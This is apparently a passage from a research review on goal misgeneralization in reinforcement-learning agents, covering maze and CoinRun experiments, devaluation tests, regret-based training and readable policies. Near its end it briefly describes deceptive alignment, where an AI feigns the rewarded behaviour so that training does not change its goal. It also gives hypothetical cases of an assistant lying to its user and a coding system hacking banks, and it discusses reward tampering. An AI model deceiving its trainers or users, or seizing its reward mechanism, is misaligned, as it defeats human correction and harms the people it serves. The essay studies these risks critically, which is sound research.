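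Sometimes two goals lead to different behaviour only when the agent becomes more skilful. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees in a grid world that never reset. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each tree it chopped, and new trees appeared more slowly when fewer were left. The chance of a new tree at each step was about 0.29 with nine trees standing, 0.17 with three, and one in a million with none.

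While the agent was bad at chopping trees, getting better at it served both the goal of chopping as fast as possible and the goal of chopping sustainably. Once the agent became good at chopping, it cut down every tree in most copies of the environment, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. The agent's own progress had created the situation that distinguished the two goals, since nobody had moved an object or changed the rules.

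An agent can have a goal even when several candidate goals fit its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues compare this to research on inferring rewards from behaviour. Some reward functions can never be told apart because one is a rescaled version of the other, but the difference does not affect what an agent does. Others differ only in situations the observer has not yet seen, and new tests can separate them. Dennett allows that two interpretations may remain equally good after all the evidence is in. He thinks there is then no further fact about which is right, and that both patterns are real.

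The argument can therefore show that a policy has a goal without showing exactly which one. For the CoinRun agent, "get the coin" is ruled out, at least as a description of its behaviour, but "get as far right as possible" and "touch the wall once" are still possible.

### A wrong belief or a wrong desire

A person who runs past a coin to the end of a level might want the coin and wrongly believe it is at the end, or might want to reach the end itself. The person has the wrong goal only in the second case. A policy network maps images to actions and need not store beliefs and desires separately, so there may be no fact about whether its belief or its desire is wrong. Langosco and colleagues say that capabilities correspond roughly to an understanding of how the environment works, and goals to an understanding of the reward, but nothing in their training method separates the two.

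Bennett discusses a similar problem with an animal that snaps at flies and sometimes swallows a fly-sized piece of bark. We could say that it always thinks it is getting a fly and is sometimes mistaken, or that it only thinks it is getting something small and dark. Bennett suggests looking at the rest of the animal's behaviour. If it also catches flies in other ways and passes up all its other chances to eat bark, then it wants flies, and the bark was a mistake. If it does nothing else involving flies or bark, we may have no grounds for choosing between the two descriptions, and perhaps we should not talk about its thoughts and wants at all.

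This approach works reasonably well for the coin. If the agent wanted coins and expected to find them at the end, seeing one on the way should change its route. It usually runs past, so someone who blames a false belief has to add that the agent also fails to recognize coins in unfamiliar places. There is some evidence that CoinRun networks detect coins ahead of them, which makes a wrong desire the simpler explanation. The cheese-tracking channels in the maze network also show that a policy can hold something like a belief about an object's location without always acting on it. It makes sense to ask whether a network's belief or its desire is wrong even if the network has no separate component for beliefs.

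The approach is less conclusive for the agent that went to a yellow gem after training on yellow lines. The agent might mistake the gem for its usual target, or it might go to anything yellow. Brown and Young collected the right sort of evidence by testing each of their maze agents on hundreds of pairs of objects, and the agents' preferences were mostly coherent. But a preference for one object over another doesn't show whether the agent mistakes it for something else. If an agent only walks to objects, we may be unable to tell which explanation is right, and then it is best to say only that it goes to yellow things.

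### The devaluation test

Psychologists developed a stricter test for separating goals from habits in animals. In experiments published in 1981, Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type regardless of what they did. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. A rat that presses the lever to get a particular food should press less once it dislikes that food. If the lever simply triggers pressing, the aversion should make no difference, because the rat acquired it without the lever present. The aversion to the earned food reduced pressing.

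Researchers usually run the final test without delivering food, so the animal cannot learn anything new from the results of its actions. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, a 2026 study, used two flavours of a nutritional drink. Before a test, each mouse could drink one flavour for 45 minutes. Mice with limited training pressed the lever less after drinking the flavour it had earned than after drinking the other, so fullness alone could not explain the difference.

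Longer training can turn the same action into a habit. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2024) describes experiments in which rats pressed less for a devalued food after moderate training, such as four daily sessions. After extensive training, such as 15 sessions, they kept pressing.

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explains the difference with ideas from reinforcement learning. In the paper's example, a rat presses a lever and then goes to the food tray, where it finds food worth 1. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and works out values when it needs them. If the food's value drops to 0, the learner follows the chain from lever to tray to food and finds that pressing is also worth 0.

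A model-free learner stores only the result of past learning, for example "pressing the lever is worth 1". That number doesn't record that the value came from food, so when the food loses its value, the number stays at 1 until the rat presses the lever again and finds the food unrewarding. Daw and colleagues identify this kind of stored value with habit.

Most of the agents in these experiments were trained with PPO, a model-free algorithm. PPO uses the reward only as a number during training, and the resulting policy contains no record of what the reward was for. Researchers also freeze the network's weights before testing and usually leave the reward out of the agent's observations. If coins became worthless during the test, the policy would receive the same images and make the same moves. Even a perfect coin-seeker would keep collecting coins, so researchers using this test would class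 it as habitual, along with the agent that runs to the wall.

A fairer version would let the agent learn about the outcome separately, as the rats did. Researchers could place a trained agent next to a coin, penalize it for touching the coin, and then test it on full levels without further training. Some model-free agents might pass, since "model-free" describes only the training algorithm, and the Sokoban agents described earlier learned to form plans under model-free training. But an ordinary policy would probably learn only to step back from a nearby coin, and behave as before when far from it.

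Drummond and Niv describe an experiment in which rats had to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. When the rats were no longer hungry, they kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. A single sequence of actions can thus begin as a habit and end as goal-directed behaviour. An agent that runs right by habit and turns toward a coin once it is close would combine the two in a similar way.

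Passing the test doesn't prove that an agent plans, either. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that an animal could pass it with a successor representation, a set of stored estimates of how often each situation will follow the present one. Multiplying these estimates by the current worth of each situation gives up-to-date values without simulating any actions.

These results show that psychologists and AI researchers mean different things by a goal. What psychologists call a habit can be sophisticated: Drummond and Niv note that people can walk home out of habit and still turn left at the right intersection. The maze agent may be doing the same thing on a larger scale, responding to each layout with a move that training has reinforced. If so, the corner is its goal in the sense that MacDermott and colleagues measure, because the corner predicts its moves, but the agent is not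 goal-directed in the psychologists' sense. The third premise is therefore true in the predictive sense of "goal" but false if a goal has to be an outcome that the agent would give up once it stopped being worth having.

### Chasing pictures of keys

The keys-and-chests agent is a difficult case because it sometimes tries to get to a cue it can never reach. It learned in mazes with more chests than keys. When tested in mazes with more keys than chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although this only delayed its reward. Langosco and colleagues describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

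Collecting the real keys fits the argument well. The keys are in different places in each maze, and the agent finds its way to them and keeps collecting them after they stop being useful. In training, the agent needed keys to open chests, so Langosco and colleagues list collecting them as an instrumental goal that the agent came to pursue for its own sake.

When the agent instead spends the rest of an episode moving towards the pictures of keys in the top right corner of the screen, the first premise fails because it never reaches them. Yet this behaviour looks more like pursuit than most cases in which the agent does reach the cue, because the agent persists without getting anything.

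No action can make the agent touch a key pictured in the display, so its MEG score for that outcome is zero. It could score high for being close to the display in the top right corner, which it can influence. A researcher who relied on MEG alone would conclude that the agent wants to be near that corner, and would miss the connection with how it behaves toward keys everywhere else.

Bennett's approach to the fly and the bark gives a better account. The agent collects real keys by many different routes, which is evidence that it pursues keys and gives us some reason to call its approach to the pictures a mistake. The rival description is that it is drawn to anything that looks like a key. Someone who wanted keys would normally give up on a picture after a few failures. This agent has no memory of earlier frames and cannot detect that it keeps failing, so its persistence is weak evidence of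 a strong desire.

An easy experiment would be to replace the pictures with a number. If the agent then went back to the remaining chests, the pictures had been attracting it. If it still went to the corner, the explanation would have to involve something other than keys.

The case suggests that the first premise is too strict. An agent can fail to reach a goal it has, and it can be wrong about what would satisfy that goal. But if we don't require success, we need other evidence of what the agent is trying to do, and here that evidence comes from all the times it succeeded.

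### Following a bot into penalties

The agent that Shah and colleagues paired with an "anti-expert" is a difficult case for a different reason, because it carried on after receiving information that its behaviour was going wrong. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner bot. In training, the bot sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, so the agent had to remember the order too. Part of the training taught the network to predict where the bot was, although following it earned no reward in itself.

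The anti-expert visits the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent's input included its most recent reward, so it could in principle have noticed the first penalty and looked for the right order itself, but it kept following the anti-expert. It scored far worse than an agent that did nothing or moved at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1. Unlike the environments in most known examples, this one was not designed to produce the failure.

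In one respect, this resembles an easier version of a devaluation test. A rat in such a test gets no food and so no feedback, whereas this agent got feedback every time it entered a sphere and had the memory to use it. The agent's situation is even closer to another test that Drummond and Niv mention, in which an action stops producing its usual outcome. A goal-directed animal stops performing the action, while an animal acting out of habit continues. By that standard, following the bot was a habit with respect to the reward.

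Staying with the bot could still be the agent's goal. The bot moves around, so following it requires turning in every direction and getting past obstacles, which a fixed preference for one direction would not explain. The devaluation test examines one outcome at a time. It shows that the agent was not following the bot to get the spheres' reward, but it leaves open whether staying with the bot had become an end in itself.

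The agent may have ignored its penalties simply because it had not learned what they mean when a partner is present. As long as the bot was an expert, following it correctly would almost never have led to a penalty, so training would have given the agent little reason to learn this, even if it had learned to respond to penalties when exploring alone. A penalty signal in the agent's input is therefore not enough to show that it knowingly did the wrong thing, because it may not have been able to use that signal in this situation.

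The very low score also creates a problem for MEG. A policy that reliably gets the worst possible result is as far from random as one that reliably gets the best, so MacDermott and colleagues' formula gives both the same goal-directedness score. They mention the option of making the score negative when a policy does worse than random. Without this change, the agent following the anti-expert could get a high score for its effect on the reward, as if it were seeking penalties. The same agent paired with the original expert would get a high score for seeking reward.

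"Follow the bot" predicts the agent's behaviour with both partners, while "seek reward" and "seek penalties" each work with only one. The bot counts as the goal here because the agent stayed with it when the reward went elsewhere. For the second and third premises, this means that reaching a cue in many new places is not enough if the cue and its rivals always appear together there. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that tests of this kind, which change the environment and check whether a goal still predicts the behaviour, might separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work.

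## Training methods that stop agents from following the cue

Langosco and colleagues largely fixed their CoinRun agents by placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels. They could do this because they knew that the end of the level was the misleading cue. In a more complicated task, the designer may not know which cue the agent will pick up, and levels that separate the cue from the reward may be very rare.

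Researchers have tried changing the levels an agent trains on, the reward it receives and the form of its policy. Each change also tests why agents follow the cue, because it alters one part of training and leaves most of the rest alone.

### Average loss and largest regret

Ordinary training maximizes expected value. Let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average in level $\theta$. The policy's expected value is the average of $V$ over the mix of training levels. Its regret in a level is how far it falls short of the best return any policy could earn there:

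$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training for minimax expected regret instead. An imagined adversary chooses the mix of levels $\Lambda$ that makes the policy's average regret as large as possible, and training looks for the policy that keeps this maximum as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[G(\pi;\theta)\big]$$

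An average can't exceed its largest term, so the adversary does best by choosing only the levels where the policy's regret is highest.

Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes, and a mouse that always goes to the corner loses 1 point in each of those mazes. Its average loss is 0.01, which is easy to miss among the ordinary fluctuations of training, but its largest regret is 1. A second mouse always seeks the cheese but wastes about 20 steps on the way, so it loses 0.02 points in every maze if the discount factor is 0.999.

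| Policy | Regret with cheese in the corner (99% of mazes) | Regret with cheese elsewhere (1%) | Average regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Seek the cheese, slowly | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Training for expected value favours the first mouse, because its average loss is half the second's, while training for minimax regret favours the second, because its largest regret is a fiftieth of the first's.

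### Two theorems

The paper's first theorem, described earlier, shows that training may end with the wrong goal if levels that separate the two goals are no more common than the error training tolerates. In that case, if a share $\beta$ of levels after training separates the goals, and in each of them some policy that is ideal for the wrong goal loses more than $C$, training may have produced a policy whose return is more than $\beta C$ below the best possible.

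The second theorem is that if a policy's largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable, its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen. The theorem assumes that the policy sees the whole level, so some policy plays every level perfectly and has no regret on any of them. The smallest achievable maximum regret is therefore 0, which means the trained policy's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on every level and so also on average over any mix.

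The guarantee requires an adversary that can choose the kinds of levels the agent will meet later and that finds the worst ones. If the adversary only comes close, the guarantee weakens in proportion. The reward must also be correct in those levels, but a designer is most likely to have specified it badly in rare cases.

If the agent sees only part of a level, as in CoinRun, some regret may be unavoidable. An agent that can't tell apart two levels that require different actions must do badly in at least one of them. The minimax criterion then doesn't reward the agent for reducing its regret on other levels below that unavoidable amount.

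Both theorems use the same symbol for the allowed training error, but coming within 0.01 of perfect in the worst level is much harder than coming within 0.01 on average. The second theorem assumes that training gets that close, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### Building the adversary

In practice, the adversary is a stored collection of 4,096 levels with an estimate of the agent's regret in each. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two versions. The simpler one, robust prioritized level replay, alternates between training the agent on levels from the collection and updating the collection. To update it, the algorithm draws new levels from the ordinary training mix, measures the agent's regret in them without training, and keeps those with the highest regret.

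The second version, ACCEL, also makes 12 small random edits to levels the agent has just trained on, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, no edit could move the cheese out of the corner. But once the collection contained a maze with the cheese elsewhere, ACCEL could fill the collection with variations on that maze.

Calculating regret requires the best possible return in a level. One estimator uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. The other computes the true maximum, which is possible in these small grids but would not be in most real tasks. For the keys-and-chests task, this required checking 21,600 possible collection orders for each level.

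When the adversary instead chose the levels where the agent scored lowest, it found mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. For most training mixes, about 80% of the mazes in its collection were unsolvable in this way, compared with 18% of ordinary corner mazes, and the agents did badly even in ordinary mazes. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because no agent can score in an unsolvable maze, so the regret there is 0.

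### Results in three grid worlds

In the corner maze, ordinary training worked only when about 10% of levels were exceptions, but all the regret-based methods worked with 1%, and some with less. The strongest combination, ACCEL with the true maximum return, worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share of exceptions the team tried, down to one level in 100,000.

At that share, the agent's success depended on ACCEL picking out a very small number of mazes and generating more like them. If each of the 256 parallel games used its own level, the published settings imply that ACCEL drew about 1.6 million new mazes during a run, only about 16 of them from the generator that placed the cheese at random.

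The network, the reward and the number of training steps were the same as in ordinary training, so the corner-seeking agents went wrong because they had too little experience of mazes in which the corner was the wrong place to go, not because the network was unable to learn to seek cheese. Regret-based training took about 80 minutes per run instead of 40, because measuring regret requires extra play.

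Extending ordinary training was a poor substitute for regret-based methods. In the task where the cheese usually sits on a dish, ordinary training at a share of 0.1% gradually stopped failing when continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

The dish task also gives some evidence that a prominent cue makes agents more likely to learn the wrong rule when exceptions are rare, and that more exceptions can overcome this bias. The agent received its view as a stack of grids, with the cheese marked in one grid and the dish in six identical ones. The team had added the copies to make the dish easier to learn from. With only one dish grid, every method was fairly robust even with few exceptions. More copies made ordinary training much more likely to produce agents that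 seek the dish, but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

### Where the practical method fails

The adversary can find mazes with the cheese outside the corner only if the training mix includes them or edits can create them. ACCEL succeeded even without such mazes in the training mix when its edits could move the cheese freely. The designers had to let the cheese's position vary, but they didn't have to identify the corner as the misleading cue.

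Regret was harder to estimate with keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it based the estimate on the best return the agent had achieved so far. The levels that separate the goals have ten keys and only three chests, so an agent is unlikely to achieve a high return by luck. If the agent has never played such a level well, this method underestimates its regret. The adversary then chooses other levels more often, and the agent gets even less practice on the levels it needs. A mouse heading for the corner is more likely to bump into cheese placed elsewhere, which would reveal the missed reward.

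The team's maps of individual agents also show places where some agents failed to reach the cheese even after regret-based training. These methods made misgeneralization rarer but did not reliably find the policy that the theorem describes.

### When no training situation separates the objectives

The failure without separating levels is an instance of a more general result. Friedl and colleagues based their 2026 proof about honest AI systems on a lemma that applies to any kind of training. It has three assumptions:

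1. In every training situation, the intended objective and some other objective have exactly the same set of best policies.
2. In some other situation, every policy that is best for the other objective does very badly on the intended one.
3. The training process guarantees only that its result is optimal for the training reward in the training situations. It may return any agent that meets this standard.

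Friedl and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, training may return an agent that misgeneralizes. They consider an agent that pursues the other objective perfectly in every situation. The first assumption implies that this agent is also optimal for the intended objective during training, so the third allows training to return it. The second assumption implies that it fails in the new situation.

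Mazes with the cheese always in the corner satisfy the first assumption, because the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. The third assumption is the least realistic. A given network and training algorithm tend to produce some policies far more often than others, as the consistent behaviour of Langosco and colleagues' agents shows. The lemma shows that misgeneralization is possible, but not how likely it is. A learner's bias could make it almost certain or very rare.

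The lemma is compatible with the minimax regret guarantee. If the adversary can produce a maze with the cheese outside the corner, that maze is a possible training situation, so the lemma's first assumption no longer holds. If it can't, the corner-seeking policy has zero regret in every available maze, and minimax regret doesn't rule it out.

The assumptions also suggest other remedies. Yang and colleagues' penalty for needless tool calls reduced the reward for the shortcut, while the task scrubbing used on the robot models changed which policies the learner was likely to find.

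### Asking a language model to judge the route

Another approach uses a language model to look for the ambiguity. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to supervise a maze agent. As in the earlier maze experiments, the cheese always lay within a region in the upper right corner, and they varied the region's size from 1 to 10.

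Researchers trained the agent normally for two-thirds of its 75 million steps, then gave GPT-4 text descriptions of mazes and the agent's routes and asked how the training might fail to generalize. In 80% of the queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location could not be told apart. It also listed other possible problems, which the researchers set aside.

Following its suggestion, they ran the agent in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere and collected 158 routes. GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of these routes and chose the better one in each. Because it tended to choose whichever route came second, it judged every pair in both orders. A second network learned to assign rewards that matched these choices, and the agent finished training in the original mazes with those rewards.

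The agents still performed perfectly in their training mazes. In fully random mazes, they did better than ordinary agents for region sizes 2 to 7 and 9, with the largest gain at size 4. At size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner, the feedback did not help.

This pattern fits the lemma. The learned reward could penalize the agent for going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, but at size 1 this never happened in the training mazes, so even a perfectly accurate reward would have had no such behavior to penalize.

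The method still needed mazes that separate the cue from the goal, because GPT-4's preferences were based on routes through them. Nait El Barj and Sautory acknowledge that training directly in those mazes would be simpler. They intend the method for cases where the designer can run an agent in new situations but can't compute the true reward there, or can't change the training environment.

GPT-4 judged whether each of 100 example routes reached the cheese. Half of them did, and GPT-4 was right 77% of the time, but it could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. A supervisor may therefore be useful without being able to do the task. Current language models would probably be better judges, although this would not help at size 1. The gains at other sizes are uncertain because the experiment compared only one agent per method at each size, and maze agents can vary considerably with the random seed.

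### A policy that a person can read

The readable decision tree for DistShift, the small grid world with lava, shows what a designer can learn by inspecting a policy. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) first presented this case study, and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* describes it at greater length.

The tree amounts to two rules: keep an empty square on the left, which makes the agent follow the wall, and don't step into lava. Neither rule refers to the goal or to the top right corner, where the goal was in training. Following these rules took the agent to the goal every time in training, so an observer might have guessed that it was heading for that corner. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck.

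Reading the tree revealed the problem, but fixing it required retraining on varied levels. A tree policy trained on a single fixed layout is as susceptible to learning the wrong rule as a neural network, and the thesis reports that networks failed in the same way.

The training method, called SYMPOL, adjusts the tree directly during reinforcement learning. A common alternative is to train a network and then fit a tree to imitate it, but the tree may behave differently from the network. In one maze with a gap in a wall of lava, a network scored 0.760 and a small tree copied from a network scored 0.458, so anyone studying that tree would have been studying a different policy. SYMPOL's tree scored 0.953.

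Direct training lowers performance in other tasks. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, SYMPOL averaged −57 points, while an ordinary network averaged 241. SYMPOL's trees also work best with inputs that already have a clear meaning, such as "lava ahead". A tree that tested single pixels of a CoinRun screen would be much harder to understand.

### Evidence and destinations

None of these studies compares cues an agent uses as evidence with cues it travels toward, but the way each method works suggests some differences.

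Regret depends only on lost reward. The PPO agent in Pong lost heavily to the "lazy" opponent, so an adversary that could choose lazy opponents should select them as readily as mazes with misplaced cheese. It would probably overlook the tag that made a language model search the web, because a needless search usually didn't reduce the model's reward. Going to the wrong place takes time and so nearly always reduces reward, which may make wrong destinations easier to detect. The loss can still be small, as when an agent collects a few extra keys before opening the last chest.

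Hiding a cue works better when the agent uses it as evidence than when the agent has learned the wrong goal. The Pong agents learned to play equally well without seeing the opponent, and covering the scoreboard helped the Sonic agents a little. If an agent has learned to go right, there is nothing on the screen to cover, and hiding the walls near the corner of a maze would keep the mouse from finding its way through that part.

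Readable decision trees also expose a misleading cue more easily than a wrong destination. The Pong tree compared the heights of the two paddles, so the misleading cue appeared in the rule itself. The DistShift tree contained no destination, so a reader had to work out where its rules would lead. Feedback based on routes exposes a wrong destination more easily than a misleading cue. A mouse that walks past the cheese to the corner is easy to recognize, whereas a Pong agent that watches its opponent looks normal until the opponent stops following the ball.

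Researchers could compare Pong directly with the corner maze to test whether one kind of cue is harder to train away. In Pong, they could make the opponent lazy in a small share of training games and measure how large that share must be, with and without regret-based selection, before the agent learns to watch the ball. They could then repeat the measurement in the maze with the same network and algorithm.

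## What the difference between a shortcut and a goal means for risk

An agent gets less reward whether it loses at Pong or walks to the wrong corner of a maze, but Langosco and colleagues think it matters which of these failures counts as pursuing a goal. An incompetent agent can only cause accidents, they argue, whereas an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach "arbitrarily bad states". Shah and colleagues likewise expect coherent behaviour to do more harm than random behaviour, and their agent that followed the anti-expert scored far worse than one that did nothing.

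### Better planning toward the wrong place

Ngo and colleagues illustrate the argument with an agent that plans ahead, such as PlaNet. If the agent's learned reward model is biased, getting better at predicting the results of its actions just makes the agent better at reaching situations that the reward model overrates.

In a made-up example, a mouse can end up in any of ten places. One has cheese, with a reward of 10, the corner has a trap, with a reward of -10, and the other eight have a reward of 0. The mouse's plan is more likely to work when its predictions are better. If the plan fails, it ends up in one of the ten places at random. The table gives the mouse's average reward.

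| Chance that the plan works | Aims for the cheese | Aims for the corner (trap there) | Aims for the corner (no trap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 6 | −6 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 10 | −10 | 0 |

If the corner contains a trap, a mouse that is skilled at getting there will reliably hurt itself. The same mouse would only miss the cheese it would have found by luck if there were no trap. CoinRun is like the case without the trap, since nothing bad happens at the end wall. The argument that competence leads to harm therefore needs a premise about where the proxy leads, as well as one about the agent.

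Ngo and colleagues offer a reason to expect harm even if nobody is trying to trigger it. Acquiring resources and staying in operation help with almost any long-term or large-scale goal, so a capable system might do both whichever of these goals it had. By contrast, a mouse that wants to reach a corner is finished when it gets there and has no use for more resources.

### What the game agents have shown

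Greater skill makes an agent more dangerous only if the agent pursues its proxy flexibly, the proxy persists through further training, and the agent uses newly learned skills to pursue it. The maze agents that find the corner in unfamiliar mazes meet the first condition fairly well. The CoinRun agent meets it less clearly, because "go right" describes most of what it does.

The best evidence on persistence comes from Brown and Young, whose agents still valued features of their first target after training on a second. Their model of training suggests why. If a maze contains both a target $g$ and a distractor $d$, the update to the agent's hidden weights is proportional to

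$$(1-\Pi_g)\,S^T\phi_g \;-\; \Pi_d\,S^T\phi_d$$

where $\Pi_g$ and $\Pi_d$ are the probabilities that the agent goes to the target and to the distractor, and $\phi_g$ and $\phi_d$ list their features. The second term lowers the value of the distractor's features, but only to the extent that the agent still goes there. If the old target never appears in the new mazes, this term is absent and nothing pushes the old preference down.

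So these preferences persisted partly because they seldom conflicted with the training reward. When a proxy does conflict with the reward, an agent can change quickly. Armstrong and colleagues found this when they retrained a CoinRun agent on moved coins for only 100,000 steps. Brown and Young's agents had also been correctly rewarded for the old target, so they were keeping a former goal rather than an accidental one.

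An agent that pursues a proxy only briefly can still do permanent damage. Shah and colleagues studied a tree-chopping agent that never stopped learning, and it eventually learned to chop sustainably after cutting down nearly all the trees. In another version, trees could not grow back once they were all gone. The agent cut them all down, and further learning could not help it after that.

Ngo and colleagues also describe how a system could protect its goal from training. Suppose the system understands that it is in training and prefers a different outcome from the one its trainers reward. If it cares only about the next step, it does what it prefers, gets a low reward, and training changes it. If it plans far ahead, it does what the trainers reward so that training doesn't change its goal and it can act on that goal later. This is called deceptive alignment. Ngo and colleagues cite experiments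 in which such behaviour often survived safety training in the largest language models, but the researchers in those experiments had deliberately trained the models to behave this way. The CoinRun agent sees one frame at a time and has no memory, so it could not do this.

There is much less evidence that agents use new skills to pursue an old proxy. Both of Brown and Young's training stages used the same maze task, so the agents had no new skill to apply. The tree-chopping agent is the closest example, since deforestation became more likely as it got better at chopping, but it was still improving at its original task. Researchers could test this directly by teaching a corner-seeking mouse to open doors in a different task and then putting a door across its route to the corner.

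Shah and colleagues fill this gap with hypothetical cases. In one, an AI assistant learns before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange Alice's social life, mostly by booking restaurants. During the pandemic Alice asks for a video call, but the assistant persuades her to eat out by telling her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID. Merely booking a restaurant during the pandemic would be much like an agent running to the end wall. Lying to Alice goes further, because the assistant has to use its knowledge and persuasive ability to keep doing what it learned before the pandemic.

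In a more extreme story, a programming system's goal is to get people to click "merge" on its code, and it hacks into banks so it can pay people to click. Shah and colleagues call this story quite implausible as written, but they know of no technical reason why such a catastrophe couldn't happen.

### Does it help to talk about goals?

A sceptic can accept all the experimental results and still regard them as ordinary robustness failures. Shah and colleagues partly agree, since they define goal misgeneralization as a subset of robustness failures. The two sides disagree about whether the word "goal" adds anything to a description of what the agent has learned to do.

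Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in 2024 that the distinction between a shortcut and a goal adds little. They reject "goal realism", the idea that a network contains a goal separate from its learned behaviour. Alex Turner's essay "Reward is not the optimization target" argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that a trained agent need not have reward as its goal or even represent it. The CoinRun agent, for example, learned to run right and shows no sign of pursuing reward itself.

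Neither argument makes a misdirected agent harmless. We can worry about a policy that reliably steers toward a bad outcome from many starting points without saying that it has a goal. The sceptics' point has more force against what people tend to infer once they call the outcome a goal. Reaching the corner in new mazes is not evidence that the mouse would resist retraining or use any new ability to get there, though both sound natural if we say that it "wants" the corner.

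"Goal" is still a useful word for prediction, as the mouse's routes through new mazes show.

### How often it happens without help

Most of the known examples of goal misgeneralization are poor evidence of how common it is. Shah and colleagues concede that they deliberately designed many of their examples to show it, and that some needed a lot of adjustment.

In the game with apples, shields and monsters, the team wanted an agent that would keep collecting shields after the monsters were gone. At first the agent just ran away from the monsters, so the team made the monsters faster. At another point it moved almost at random, perhaps because the apples and shields were so close together that planning a route helped little. The tree game began as a variation on the same idea, but the agent usually didn't even learn to collect shields. Once the team removed the shields, the game worked fairly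 quickly. The example in which a language model output the question "What's 6?" worked immediately.

Other attempts failed. The team suspected that a language model trained to summarize news might invent facts when it summarized essays that contained no facts. It sometimes did, but its behaviour seemed more odd than purposeful.

The researchers did not deliberately induce the failure in two of their five main examples. One is the agent that followed its partner bot, although someone still had to introduce a misleading bot to reveal the problem. The other is InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting, which may have come from faulty feedback rather than goal misgeneralization. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that ratings of such answers were noisy, with some raters preferring the harmful answer.

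To better measure how common goal misgeneralization is, Shah and colleagues suggest listing features that never change during training, varying each one in tests, and counting how often the agent competently pursues the wrong goal. Tests on the altered Atari games come close, but they mainly measured lost points, which don't show whether the agent pursued the wrong goal or simply failed.

### The coin in reports on AI risk

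CoinRun has become a standard example in writing about much more powerful systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use it in the second *International AI Safety Report* to explain how an AI system can become misaligned. They write that when researchers moved the coin, the agent "ignored the coin and navigated to its original location instead".

This is slightly wrong about what the agent learned, since Langosco and colleagues' agent ran straight past the coin's usual location when it could walk through the end wall. The sentence would better describe the mouse that went to the corner. "Ignored" is also a little too strong, because the agents in that study missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have. But the example supports the report's general point that an agent can learn the wrong lesson from its training.

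*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, whose lead author is also Yoshua Bengio, draws more from the same experiment. It uses the coin to show that specifying a goal correctly is not enough, and the experiment does establish this. It adds that such failures are "not unlikely" because deployment always differs from training in some way. The experiment can't show how likely they are, because that depends heavily on how often training breaks the coincidence.

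The paper also says that goal misgeneralization alone would be enough to produce misaligned agency and "the catastrophic risks to humanity that follow". Whether those risks follow depends on its other arguments, such as its argument about reward tampering, in which an AI takes control of the mechanism that delivers its rewards. The paper compares this to a trained bear that grows strong enough to take the fish from its trainer's hands. It counts reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralization, but one that requires the agent to understand how its rewards are produced. The coin agent's behavior is not evidence about whether an agent with that understanding would start to seek the reward itself.

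*Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems, calls experiments of this kind the "most direct empirical evidence for spontaneous goal emergence". They may well be the most direct evidence available, but "spontaneous" is misleading because the agents' designers put every coin against a wall to see what would happen.

### Language-model agents

Today's most capable agents are built on language models, and there is little evidence that they acquire lasting proxies the way the game agents did. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute to a loss of human control. Only one study, by Betley and colleagues, counted as evidence on goal misgeneralization.

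Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each study measured the right thing, covered enough of it, and would generalize to real use. They rated the study of goal misgeneralization "proceed with caution" on all three counts, which gave the property an overall rating of "weakly plausible". This label describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the risk. Uuk and colleagues thought the models' behaviour might have been random or inconsistent, and they called the property poorly defined. They stopped looking for studies in August 2025, so the rating does not cover the much more capable agents released since.

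Language-model agents sometimes pursue a proxy within a single task. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) lists several ways tool-using models lose track of their objective. A model may replace the objective with "a simpler proxy" from the start, or it may understand the objective and then let a difficult subgoal displace it. These failures resemble the behavior of the agent that collected every key before opening the last chest. But to count as a persistent proxy, the same substitution would have to recur across many tasks and survive further training.

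Language models most resemble the game-playing agents in how they are trained. Both learn from feedback on their behaviour, and several rules may fit that feedback equally well. Language models also go through several stages of training, which is why Brown and Young studied agents trained in stages. However, their results come from one small type of network in one kind of maze, with at most two training stages.

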